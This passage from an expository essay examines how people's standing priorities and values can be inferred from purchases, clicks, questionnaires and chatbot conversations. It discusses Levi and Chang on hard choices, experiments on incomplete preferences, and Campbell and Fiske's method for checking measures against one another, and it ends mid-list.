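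Suppose Iris is in each mood half the time. She then buys the better of two coffees 50 per cent of the time, whether it costs $2, $5 or $8 more. An economist who put those percentages into the logit model would calculate a weight of zero for both price and quality, and might conclude that Iris cares about neither. Yet she would never pay more for the same coffee, or take a worse one at the same price. An observer could discover this by offering her pairs of coffees that differ only in price or only in quality. Iris always cares about both, but she doesn't trade one for the other at a fixed rate, so no single set of weights describes her.

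### Several rankings at once

Isaac Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) is one of the two books that Edelman's footnote suggests for interpreting purchases and clicks. Levi denies that a rational person must have a single ranking of her options that balances all her values. She often has to choose before she has resolved a conflict between her values, and while the conflict lasts, several rankings are permissible for her. An option is admissible if it comes first on at least one permissible ranking, and Levi thinks a rational choice only has to be admissible.

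Treating two rankings as permissible is different from being unsure which one is correct. Suppose Iris thought it equally likely that cheapness should count for 90 per cent and quality for 10, or the reverse. Averaging the two would settle the weights at 50 per cent each. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, makes this argument about probabilities, following the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who suspends judgement between two sets of probabilities can't express her indecision by giving odds on each, because the odds would combine them into one. Levi takes a similar view of value judgements.

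Suppose a shop sells three coffees, each with a score out of 10 for cheapness and for quality.

| Coffee | Cheapness | Quality | Total if cheapness counts 20% | Total if it counts 50% | Total if it counts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If cheapness has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. Whatever w is, A or B totals at least 5, so C never comes first. Levi's rule lets Iris buy A or B but not C, although C may look like a sensible compromise.

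Levi calls an option like C "second worst" because both opposed rankings place it between the other two but closer to the worst than to the best. In his example about the Iraq War, Tony wants to withdraw at once and George wants to stay. They agree on how good each outcome would be but not on how likely it is, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. If both rate it closer to their last choice than to their first, Levi's rule permits them to leave at once or to stay, but forbids the phased withdrawal.

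A better compromise could be admissible. If C scored 6 on both features, it would come first whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. But Iris's two moods correspond to weights of 0 and 1, and even the improved C would not come first at either weight. Levi requires every weighted average of two permissible rankings to be permissible too, arguing that an average preserves every comparison on which the two rankings agree. Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish accept his rule for choosing but reject this requirement.

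Levi and three critics, including Schervish and Seidenfeld, compare his rule with two others in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. They apply the rules to conflicting probabilities, but we can apply them to weights in the same way. Suppose every weight from 0 to 1 is permissible.

- Levi's rule permits A and B.
- Maximality permits any option unless a single rival beats it on every permissible ranking. It permits all three coffees, because A beats C only when w is above 0.4, and B beats C only when w is below 0.6.
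- Gamma-maximin judges each option by its lowest total on any permissible ranking. That total is 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, so it requires Iris to buy C.

Levi considers maximality too lax as a standard of rationality. An observer who only wants to predict what Iris will buy could try all three rules, but would have to offer her all three coffees together. If the shop sold only A and C, Levi's rule would permit her to buy C, because C ranks first when w is below 0.4. The rule would also permit C if the shop sold only B and C, because C would then rank first when w is above 0.6. It forbids C only when A and B are both on the shelf. The logit model instead predicts that adding B to the shelf will not change the ratio of C purchases to A purchases.

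If Iris bought C from the full shelf once, she might have picked up the wrong packet. But in a logit model that gives positive weights to cheapness and quality, C's expected share of her purchases is below a third, however random her choices are. If she bought it half the time over many trips, the analyst should doubt either the model or the list of features. Perhaps each extra point of cheapness or quality matters less to her than the one before. If value rises with the square root of the score, equal weights give C a total of 2, while A and B each get about 1.6. Or C may have a feature that the analyst left off the list, such as a resealable tin.

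### Options on a par

Ruth Chang wrote the other book in Edelman's footnote. Levi's theory is about a person who has not resolved a conflict between her values, whereas Chang's is about how the options themselves compare. Most philosophers assume that if two things are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two comparable things can also be "on a par", which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

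Her case starts from the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. One of her examples has three premises.

1. A cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea.
2. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea.
3. The more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee.

If the coffee and the original tea were equally good, anything better than the tea would also be better than the coffee. Premises 2 and 3 therefore imply that the two drinks are not equally good, and by premise 1, neither is better.

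A sceptic could reply that one drink does taste better and you can't tell which. Chang answers that you have special authority over what tastes better to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of one drink fades while you taste the other, so she offers a second example of two dresses you can see side by side. The appeal to special authority is less convincing for careers, since people are often wrong about which job would suit them. There she relies on cases in which well-informed people deliberate carefully and still conclude that neither option is better.

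The philosopher Joseph Raz accepts the small-improvement argument but concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang disagrees, and asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a long line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks such a small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, we can work back up the line one sculptor at a time and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

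Chang accepts that small differences sometimes matter in this way. Suppose we call one outcome better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people's well-being is (10, 9) in one outcome and (9, 10) in another, the outcomes are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first. She therefore limits her principle to cases where a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another, as with price and quality.

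Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's reasoning relies on the vagueness of the word "comparable". If so, it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too.

Other philosophers think "better" is the vague word. Some ways of making "tastes better" precise would rank the coffee first, and others the tea. Premises 1 and 3 would then be neither true nor false, and the small-improvement argument would not establish its conclusion. John Broome defends this view in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. If we imagine the journey becoming safer, leaving seems to get steadily closer to being the better option.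 Vagueness can account for this, because leaving becomes better on more and more ways of making "better" precise. If there were instead a range in which leaving was definitely not better, worse or equally good, it would be harder to see how leaving could get closer to being better within that range. Broome considers this evidence inconclusive.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that we can settle a vague case by decree. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, we can just decide to call him bald. But if a teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, declaring one the winner leaves the question open. Chang calls this open question "resolutional remainder". A record of which painting the teacher picked would look the same whether or not there was any remainder.

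### How much data a small improvement needs

Suppose Iris often chooses between the same coffee and tea, and takes each about half the time. She may be exactly indifferent, find them on a par, or have an unresolved conflict, or she may have settled weights that make the two nearly equal and choose partly at random. One test, based on the small-improvement argument, is to make the tea slightly better or cheaper and see whether she chooses it more often.

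If Iris was indifferent between the drinks, she should take the tea every time once it is slightly improved, provided she notices the change. Levi (2004), in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*, discusses Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally good bales of hay. It chooses for the best whichever bale it takes. Iris does not if her values conflict, because whichever drink she takes, the other is better on another permissible ranking. That may still be true after the tea is slightly improved, so she may go on taking either drink. She may also go on taking either if the drinks are on a par. If she has settled weights and some randomness, she should take the tea slightly more often.

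The last of these changes is very hard to detect. In the logit model, the share rises from 50 to 55 per cent when the difference in V rises by about 0.2. A 50-cent discount would be enough to cause this for someone with Ana's price weight of −0.4 per dollar. An observer who already knew that the earlier share was exactly 50 per cent would need about 780 comparable choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At one choice a week, that would take 15 years. An observer who also had to measure the earlier share would need nearly 1,600 choices before the discount and as many after it.

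A bigger discount would need less data. A reduction of $2.75 would raise the tea's share to 75 per cent for someone with Ana's price weight, and about 30 choices would be enough to detect the increase. But a discount that large might make the tea clearly better even for someone who had found the drinks on a par, so it would no longer distinguish between the explanations.

More data may not help distinguish unresolved conflict from noise. Levi's rule determines which options are admissible but not how often a person will take each. If Iris uses whatever weighting occurs to her that day, a small improvement to the tea will lead her to choose it on a few more days, and her record will look like that of someone who has settled weights but chooses with some randomness.

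Chang describes a sequence of choices that would be evidence that a person isn't indifferent between two options. A woman who finds banking and interior design hard to compare arbitrarily chooses interior design. She is then offered the same banking job without its year-end bonus, finds that comparison hard too, and takes the job, ending up with something worse than she could have had at the start. Had she been indifferent between the original two careers, she would have preferred design to the job without the bonus. Chang calls this loss "normative leakage". She notes that it can't happen if hard cases are vague and people choose consistently, because no way of making "better" precise would support both choices. Chang thinks hard cases do not in fact prevent the loss in this way.

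In a purchase history, the same pattern would look like a violation of GARP. An analyst who found it could rule out exact indifference as the explanation, but a careless shopper whose priorities have fixed weights might also produce it.

### Letting people postpone or toss a coin

Economists call a person's preferences incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The term covers unresolved conflict (Levi), incomparability (Raz) and parity (Chang), so evidence of incomplete preferences does not show which account is right. Researchers look for incomplete preferences by giving people alternatives to choosing between the options.

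The experiment in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred fell short of maximising a single ranking mainly because they sometimes hesitated, rather than because of the choices they made. A model in which people can't compare some options described most of these participants better than one in which they can rank everything.

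Some evidence also suggested that people who had to choose learned their own preferences by thinking about them, without any new information. The gap in consistency between their choices and the other group's narrowed during the experiment. Having to choose may therefore help people settle a conflict. If so, a long purchase history could include purchases from before and after a shopper decided how much quality is worth to her, and one set of weights for the whole history would not describe her priorities in either period.

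Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, studied choices between gambles for money. About 40 per cent of participants said at least once, though infrequently, that they could not rank the options. Participants were more inconsistent when they were required to choose an option. Nielsen and Rigotti also found indirect signs of incomplete preferences, meaning an inability to rank some options, in up to 98 per cent of people, but this is weaker evidence than a participant's own statement. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) also used gambles. About half of its participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts, and mistakes could not explain the pattern.

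People may also defer because they are indifferent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a way to identify indifference directly. In the experiment, 138 people saw 50 menus of consumer goods and could choose more than one item from each. Most people's choices came close to fitting a single ranking of the goods, typically with more than three ties. A shopper who switches between two products may therefore have a complete ranking in which the two are tied. A later version also compares people who must pick something with people who may pick nothing. Picking several goods suggests indifference, while picking none suggests indecision.

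Letting people randomise raises the same problem. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, write that someone might deliberately leave a choice to chance because she is indifferent, because she is hedging and prefers a mixture to either option alone, or because she cannot rank the options. They worked out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could explain, and treated any others as evidence that a person could not rank the options. Choices that did not fit expected utility theory often did not fit these broader classes either. *Difficult Decisions* also links such choices to deliberate randomising.

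If Iris is happy to toss a coin between coffee and tea, an observer could test whether she is indifferent by making the tea slightly better. If she was indifferent, she should now take the tea without tossing. If she notices the improvement and still wants to toss, she probably wasn't indifferent, though she may be hedging. This test could need far fewer observations than counting how many cups of each she drinks, because she says outright whether she would leave the choice to chance.

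Charging a small fee to postpone the choice could also help distinguish conflict from indifference. If Iris is indifferent, she has no reason to pay five cents to decide tomorrow, since she can have either drink now. If she pays, she may want time to resolve a conflict, or she may hope to read a review first. The observer could rule out the second reason by making sure she gets no new information overnight. Refusing to pay would be weaker evidence of indifference, because she might be conflicted and expect to be just as undecided tomorrow.

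Three of these five experiments used gambles, where a person may be unable to rank the options because she doesn't know the odds. Those three are therefore only indirect evidence about conflicts between price and quality. Ordinary records also seldom show that a person has postponed a choice. If Iris leaves two coffees in an online basket for three evenings and buys neither, she may be torn between them, or she may be waiting for payday.

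## Checking and combining the estimates

Suppose software estimates from Gus's shopping records that he looks for low prices. An observer can't inspect that priority directly, so she has to check the estimate against something else, such as a questionnaire, an expert's reading of the records, Gus's own verdict or his later choices.

Gus could fill out a questionnaire about how much price matters to him. His answers wouldn't depend on his shopping records, but they would cover only the topics on the questionnaire, and he might describe the shopper he would like to be. Many questionnaires are also about life in general, whereas Gus may look for low prices only when he buys groceries.

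An expert can look for evidence against a priority as well as for it. But if she reads the same records as the software, she lacks the same information. If Gus was buying coffee for a neighbour with little money, both could infer that he wanted cheap coffee for himself, and their agreement would make the wrong estimate seem correct.

Gus knows who the coffee was for, so he could correct that mistake if he were shown the estimate. But he might accept a wrong estimate because it is flattering or well argued, or reject a correct one because he has never noticed the habit it describes.

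A shopper's later choices don't depend on how he describes himself, but his usual brand is enough to predict most of them. If the software estimates that he'll pay at most $7, a stricter test is whether he stops buying that brand once it costs more. Even if the estimate was right when the software made it, he might keep buying the brand because he now earns more.

### Predicting questionnaire answers from digital records

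Questionnaires are a convenient standard for large studies because thousands of people can fill them in. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) compares questionnaires with a month of digital records from 7,633 Americans. Of these, 5,008 shared their desktop browsing and 2,625 shared their phone browsing and app use. The records listed the websites people visited but not the pages they read.

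The participants answered questions about Schwartz's ten values and about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each value and concern, the researchers split the participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. They trained software to predict which half a person belonged to, then tested it on people whose records they had left out of the training.

The accuracy measure, AUROC, is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a random person from the high half than to a random person from the low half. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The software averaged around 60 per cent for values, and ranged from 58 per cent (fairness) to 67 per cent (purity) for moral concerns. It achieved 90 per cent at telling men from women.

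An AUROC of 60 per cent is not much help in judging one person. If the software's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each half, the software would put about 57 per cent of people in the correct half. With an AUROC of 90 per cent, it would put about 82 per cent in the correct half.

Some of the best predictors were political or religious. People who used Bible apps and read Fox News tended to score high on purity, and readers of the *Huffington Post* tended to score low on authority. The software may therefore have partly learned to recognise groups with different average values, which helps less with telling one churchgoer from another. Kalimeri and colleagues also point out that two people can spend the same amount of time on Wikipedia reading about different things, a difference their records could not show.

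Spending records might be more informative about traits that concern money. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire studied 2,193 users of a British money-management app who answered a short questionnaire and shared a year of bank transactions. The software used the share of each person's spending in each of 279 categories, such as supermarkets and insurance, and patterns in which businesses they paid.

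Gladstone and colleagues' predictions from spending correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.33 for materialism, but at an average of only 0.15 for the Big Five traits. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in materialism scores. People who scored high on materialism spent relatively more on jewellery and gave less to charity. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that the correlation for materialism would have been 0.42 if the three-question scale had been free of random error. The scale may also have measured something besides materialism. One item was "I'd be happier if I could afford to buy more things", and a person might agree with it because she is short of money.

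The software could have succeeded partly by guessing people's age and gender, but spending also contained information that age and gender did not. Averaged over all seven traits in the study, predictions from age and gender alone correlated with the questionnaire at 0.11, compared with 0.19 for spending alone and 0.20 for all three combined. More months of data helped only up to a point. The average correlation was 0.15 with one month of transactions and had already reached 0.19 with six.

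Gladstone and colleagues suggest that spending is a noisy signal because people pay fixed bills and buy things for partners and children. Earlier studies had predicted the Big Five traits considerably better from Facebook activity than Gladstone's team did from spending. The team thinks this may be because people use Facebook to express who they are, whereas bank records are a by-product of daily life. But the questionnaires used to measure these traits also ask people to describe themselves. Someone who exaggerates her generosity on Facebook may also do so in the questionnaire, so software could predict her answers well without learning how generous she is.

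### Questionnaires and people's own words

Low accuracy can also come from the questionnaire. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues compared the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate the importance of 57 items, with people's own written descriptions. They asked 767 people recruited online to complete the survey and to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and at least another six about what they had done in the past week.

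Software searched the essays for groups of words that tended to occur together. It found 16 themes in the essays on values, such as religion, honesty and family, and 27 in the accounts of the week, such as chores, gaming and pet care. Each person's score for a theme was the percentage of her words that belonged to it.

The themes from the essays on values were related to 14 of the 27 weekly themes, while the survey scores were related to only six. One participant whose survey scores showed no strong values had written about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive.

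Boyd and colleagues conclude that people's own words are a better guide to their values than fixed questions, but their comparison favours the essays. The same person wrote both essays during the same survey, so someone who brings up her children whenever she can will score high on family themes in both. The essays also had 16 chances to match each weekly theme, compared with ten for the survey. And the researchers counted any correlation of at least 0.1 as a relationship, though a correlation of 0.1 explains only 1 per cent of the variation.

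They found a similar pattern in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. This time they removed any words from the activity themes that also belonged to the value themes, so that no word could count toward both. Both sets of scores still came from the same posts.

Even so, an open question can bring up considerations that a questionnaire leaves out. An observer interested in standing priorities could ask a more specific question than the one in this study. For example, "What do you look for when you buy coffee?" is open-ended, like the essay question, but focuses on one recurring situation, like Edelman's interviews.

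### Reading values from a shopping episode

Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Value*, used experts as their standard. The researchers, from Peking University and Alibaba, collected 5,440 shopping episodes from Alibaba's website Taobao. Each episode consisted of a purchase and the shopper's actions in the same product category during the preceding day. Episodes averaged 341 actions, including searching, comparing specifications, reading reviews, checking coupons and writing to customer service.

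To decide which values to look for, the researchers had language models sort statements from Amazon reviews into candidate values. Psychologists helped them reduce these to 30. The researchers later dropped two because they were hard to judge from a single episode. The other 28 became the labels, among them brand trust, perceived risk and how well a product works. About three-quarters of episodes had more than one label. Episodes with too little evidence were tagged "none" to avoid guessing.

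The language model GPT-5.4 condensed each log into a summary. Software then compared the summary with descriptions of the behaviour typical of each value and scored each match from 0 to 3. An episode's score for a value was the weighted average of that value's match scores, minus the average score across all values. If the match scores for brand trust averaged 2.4 and the average across all values was 0.9, brand trust would score 1.5. Values with high scores became proposed labels. The software then searched for evidence against these labels, and people corrected the results.

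The researchers used 4,352 of these episodes to train the model, 544 to adjust it, and another 544 for the final test. Three psychologists had labelled the test episodes from scratch, settling their disagreements by discussion.

The researchers trained B2V-Verifier, a version of the small language model Qwen3-8B, to check one value at a time and classify the evidence as supporting it, not supporting it or insufficient. They wanted to discourage hasty conclusions. Someone who buys an expensive product may still care about price, for example, and someone who reads reviews may not be worried about risk.

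They measured success mainly by macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose the experts gave the label "brand trust" to 100 episodes. A model gives it to 80, and 60 of those are correct. Its precision, the share of its labels that are correct, is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the experts' labels that it finds, is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. The F1 score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

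which is 0.67 here. Now suppose the experts gave a rarer label to ten episodes, and the model gives it to four and is right about two. Its F1 for that label is 0.29. Macro-F1 is the average over all the labels, which for these two is 0.48. A rare label counts as much as a common one, so a model can't get a high score by recognising only the most popular values.

B2V-Verifier achieved a macro-F1 of 0.615, compared with 0.417 for GPT-5, the best general model tested. The others included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-235B. B2V-Verifier was trained on thousands of labelled episodes, from which it could learn how the annotators applied their rules. The general models had no such training, although some of their prompts included definitions and examples. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer general models may do better.

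Letting the model answer "insufficient" helped. Without that option in training, its macro-F1 fell to 0.563.

The models differed much less in identifying the main value in each episode. B2V-Verifier matched the experts' choice in 65.2 per cent of the 544 episodes and Kimi K2.6 in 63.2 per cent, a difference of about 11 episodes. The trained model's advantage was mostly in finding the other values and the rarer ones.

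These scores measure agreement with psychologists, because nobody asked the shoppers what they had been looking for. If a shopper was running an errand for someone else and the psychologists mistook this for the shopper's own concern about price, the model would score higher for making the same mistake. As with clicks, inferring motives from behaviour requires a theory, and here it came from the annotation rules.

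An episode also covers only about a day. A man who reads every review before buying a pushchair may be worried about safety that week and never read a review again. To test for a lasting priority, researchers would need to label several episodes from the same shopper in different months and see whether the same value recurred. They would also need episodes that end without a purchase, like Iris's three evenings with two coffees in her basket, because this dataset has none.

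### Asking people to judge their own portraits

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) let people judge what software had inferred about them. Over several weeks, twenty people in their twenties sent an average of 159 messages each to Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend and did not ask directly about values. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values, and a language model predicted their answers from their chats.

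Each participant then saw two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought the chart from their own answers described them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought she had chosen too many middle answers, which she considered typical of Koreans. For these two, their own answers were a doubtful standard for judging the model's.

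The model's scores correlated with the questionnaire at about 0.58. Some of this agreement may come from values that most people rank in much the same order. If nearly everyone puts benevolence above power, a model could predict that order without learning anything about the person. One could check this by testing whether each person's chart matched their own answers better than it matched other people's.

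The model also tended to infer that something mattered little to a person who hadn't mentioned it. One participant rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard the low rating as an error that a fluent explanation encouraged him to accept.

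The model may still have been right that national security isn't a standing priority of his. That would be true if he never thinks about it unprompted, even if he considers it important when a questionnaire brings it up. But the chats were weak evidence for this too, because people seldom discuss national security with a friend who is asking about their weekend.

In another part of the study, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that an answer sounded like them. The software had written some answers from their chats, some from randomly chosen values and some to express the opposite of their views. Depending on the question, average ratings were 4.80 to 4.95 for the answers based on chats, 3.35 to 3.70 for the random answers and 2.27 to 3.10 for the opposite answers. The random answers scored close to the middle of the scale partly because some people found them pleasant or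 general enough to fit anyone.

A person's approval of a description of her priorities is hard to interpret unless we know how readily she would approve of a wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of people accept a correct description and 60 per cent accept an incorrect one. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so approval raises a 20 per cent probability that the description is correct to about 27 per cent.

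### Campbell and Fiske's test

All these standards are imperfect, so an observer may want to use several and see whether they agree. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske explain what kind of agreement to look for in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They point out that every score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. For example, friends' ratings of a woman's honesty and politeness may agree because of a halo effect.

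A researcher must measure at least two traits, each in at least two ways, to separate traits from methods. Campbell and Fiske then look for four things.

1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that differ in both trait and method.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
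4. The traits should be related to one another in much the same pattern whichever method is used.

Campbell and Fiske found that few published measures passed. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test. The ratings seem to have mostly measured whether classmates had a good opinion of the child, though they would have looked highly reliable to anyone who saw only them.

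Assertiveness did better in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46, and neither correlated as strongly with any of the four other traits that Campbell and Fiske chose to represent the full set. For "unshakable poise", the two kinds of rating correlated at only 0.14.

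Researchers could also apply the test to digital records. If a browsing-based score for purity predicted answers about loyalty and authority just as well as it predicted answers about purity, it would probably be measuring general conservatism rather than a concern for purity.

### When sources share an error

In an invented example, an observer measures how much a group of shoppers prioritize low prices and healthy food. The observer measures each priority in three ways, by asking the shoppers, by asking their friends, and by estimating attribute weights from the shoppers' purchases. The table shows how the six measures correlate across the group, with the correlations between different measures of the same priority in bold.

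| | Price, self-report | Health, self-report | Price, reputation | Health, reputation | Price, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, self-report | 0.42 | | | | |
| Price, reputation | **0.52** | 0.42 | | | |
| Health, reputation | 0.42 | **0.52** | 0.42 | | |
| Price, purchases | **0.30** | 0.00 | **0.12** | 0.00 | |
| Health, purchases | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.00 | **0.12** | 0.09 |

The highest correlation, 0.52, is between what people say about themselves and what their friends say about them. It passes Campbell and Fiske's comparisons because it exceeds the correlation between different priorities, 0.42, but only by 0.10. A person's reputation for looking for low prices predicts her claim to eat healthily almost as well as it predicts her claim to look for low prices.

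The reason, in this example, is that some people like to seem sensible. They exaggerate both priorities in the questionnaire and in conversation, and their friends believe them. Suppose the wish to seem sensible correlates at 0.65 with every self-report and every reputation. The priority itself correlates at 0.5 with the self-report and at only 0.2 with the reputation. If the two priorities and the wish to seem sensible are unrelated to one another, the correlation between self-report and reputation for the same priority is

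0.5 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.10 + 0.42 = 0.52.

Only 0.10 of the agreement comes from the priority. The other 0.42 is false agreement, like that between a witness and someone who repeats his story.

Purchases correlate with self-reports at only 0.30, but this is better evidence because the whole correlation is specific to price. A shopper's purchases of cheap food don't predict whether she says she eats healthily. The pair still fails Campbell and Fiske's third comparison because self-reports about price and health correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.42, which is a reason to be wary of the questionnaire.

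An observer who didn't know how the example was built might wonder whether people who look for low prices really tend to look for healthy food. If so, the two priorities should also correlate in their purchases, but the correlation there is only 0.09. Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement helps catch this kind of discrepancy.

Shared errors also affect the result when the observer combines the sources. In the example, purchases correlate at 0.6 with the priority itself. The next table shows how accurately each measure, or the plain average of several, would track how much people look for low prices.

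| Evidence about price | Correlation with the priority |
|---|---|
| Reputation | 0.20 |
| Self-report | 0.50 |
| Purchases | 0.60 |
| Self-report and reputation | 0.40 |
| Self-report and purchases | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.59 |

Adding reputation to the self-report makes the estimate worse, because reputation adds more of the same exaggeration and little information about the priority. Adding purchases improves the estimate, because their errors differ from those in the self-report and partly cancel them out. The average of all three is slightly less accurate than purchases alone.

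An observer could do better by giving the sources unequal weights. In this example, the best weights would raise the correlation to 0.69, hardly better than averaging the self-report and purchases and ignoring reputation. But to find those weights, the observer would need to know how accurate each source is and which errors the sources share. With real people, she could only estimate these from a table of correlations like the one above and assumptions about what the sources have in common.

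It may be easier to look for sources whose errors are likely to differ. Asking a second friend who has heard the same talk about thrift won't help much. A friend who goes shopping with her and sees what she picks up and puts back would have better information.

### When sources disagree

Sometimes two measures of the same priority hardly correlate. Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations, and each could apply to people who say they look for low prices but whose purchases don't reflect it.

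Both measures may be poor. The questionnaire might have one vague question about money, and the shop might have records of only four purchases per person. In that case, the observer needs better data before she can conclude anything about the shoppers.

Or one measure may capture something other than priorities. If everybody in the group looks for low prices but some people live beside an expensive shop and can't travel, their purchases will mainly reflect where they live. The observer could check whether estimates from purchases correlate more strongly with distance from a cheaper shop than with what people say about price.

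The remaining possibility is that the person has no single priority to measure. A woman may compare every price in the supermarket and never look at one in a bookshop. Her answer to a general question about price would then depend on which shop she had in mind, and neither her grocery receipts nor her book purchases would show it was wrong. The observer should ask her about groceries and books separately, and compare each answer with her purchases of that kind.

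## From a priority to what a person values for its own sake

Suppose several good sources agree that a woman compares every price in the supermarket. She may think of thrift as part of living well, or she may hate comparing prices and do it only because the rent is due. Price is a standing priority for her in both cases, but she values thrift for its own sake only in the first.

### Instrumental and constitutive policies

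Edelman gives the example of a worker who speaks carefully because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. He could weigh his words every working day for ten years without caring about precision. His attentional policy is instrumental because he keeps it only for a specific result, staying employed. A driver who watches the road to avoid crashing also has an instrumental policy.

In another example, Edelman decides to be more honest with his friends and tells one of them about a struggle he is having. Afterwards the friendship feels closer, he finds it easier to think of what to say, and the friend turns out to be helpful. He takes these benefits as evidence for a larger claim, that honesty is part of a good friendship or of the person he wants to be. He calls a policy that rests on this kind of judgement "constitutive".

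The worker needs to know fairly completely how speaking carefully helps and hurts him, and he should stop doing it if a more relaxed boss takes over. Someone who thinks honesty belongs in friendship doesn't have to recalculate before each conversation, and one awkward evening gives her little reason to change her mind. She would reconsider if she thought she had misjudged what good friendships are like.

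Edelman suggests several questions for telling the two kinds of policy apart.

| Question | Answer if the policy is instrumental | Answer if it is constitutive |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you do this? | A few reasons that point to one result | Many loosely connected reasons, and a sense that there are more to discover |
| What if the result came anyway? | She would drop the policy and feel free to attend to something else | She would keep it |
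| Would you let a clone do it for you? | Gladly | She would rather do it herself |
| Where is your attention while you do it? | Partly on whether the result is coming | Wholly on what she is doing |

He finds that the answers almost always agree, but he gives no figures. He also applies the second question to himself. He used to choose colleagues for their brilliance, effectiveness and sense of play, and later began to look first for people who were excited by the same long-term trends. His teams now seem more likely to stay together, but he says he would keep hiring this way even if they weren't. Such predictions can be wrong. The careful worker, for example, may expect to relax once his boss leaves, then find that loose talk has started to bother him.

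### What a record can test

A receipt doesn't include the shopper's reasons, so it doesn't help answer the first question. A browsing log may include a few if she writes reviews, but reviewers usually explain why they liked a product, and rarely why they always look for the same thing.

Records can sometimes show whether a person values a priority for its own sake when their circumstances change. The student who bought the cheapest of everything for one lean year stopped when she began to earn a salary. She then had enough money without checking prices, so her thrift was probably just a means to having enough. If she had kept checking prices, that would have been weaker evidence that she valued thrift for its own sake, because she might have continued out of habit.

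Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five people who check prices values thrift for its own sake. A year after a large pay rise, 90 per cent of this group still check prices, as do 30 per cent of the others. If someone still checks prices at that point, the probability that she values thrift for its own sake rises from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. If she has stopped, it falls to about 3 per cent.

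A shopper's choice to delegate a task or do it personally can suggest whether they value the task itself or only its result. If a man signs up for software that finds him the lowest grocery prices and never compares prices again, he probably compared them to save money. A woman who buys flour and yeast every week, although the shop sells good bread for less, seems to want to do the baking herself. But she may prefer the taste of her own bread, and a shopper who refuses the software may distrust it rather than enjoy comparing prices.

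The question about attention is the hardest to answer from a record. A website might log a man posting a joke and then reloading the page twelve times in an hour to count the likes, which suggests he is partly thinking about the result. If he doesn't reload it, he could be absorbed in his next joke or wondering about the likes while he washes up.

Purchases and clicks can therefore more easily show that a policy is instrumental than that it is constitutive. For the careful worker, a friend who has heard him talk when his boss wasn't around is likely to help more than either kind of record.

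### Counting only meaningful choices

Economists who use revealed preference to measure welfare assume that people are better off with what they prefer. As Edelman points out, Samuelson himself warned in his 1938 paper that nothing in it addressed welfare economics. Edelman proposes a narrower measure, which he calls meaningful choice. His argument has five premises.

1. What a person chooses depends on which options she finds, and her attentional policies affect which ones she finds.
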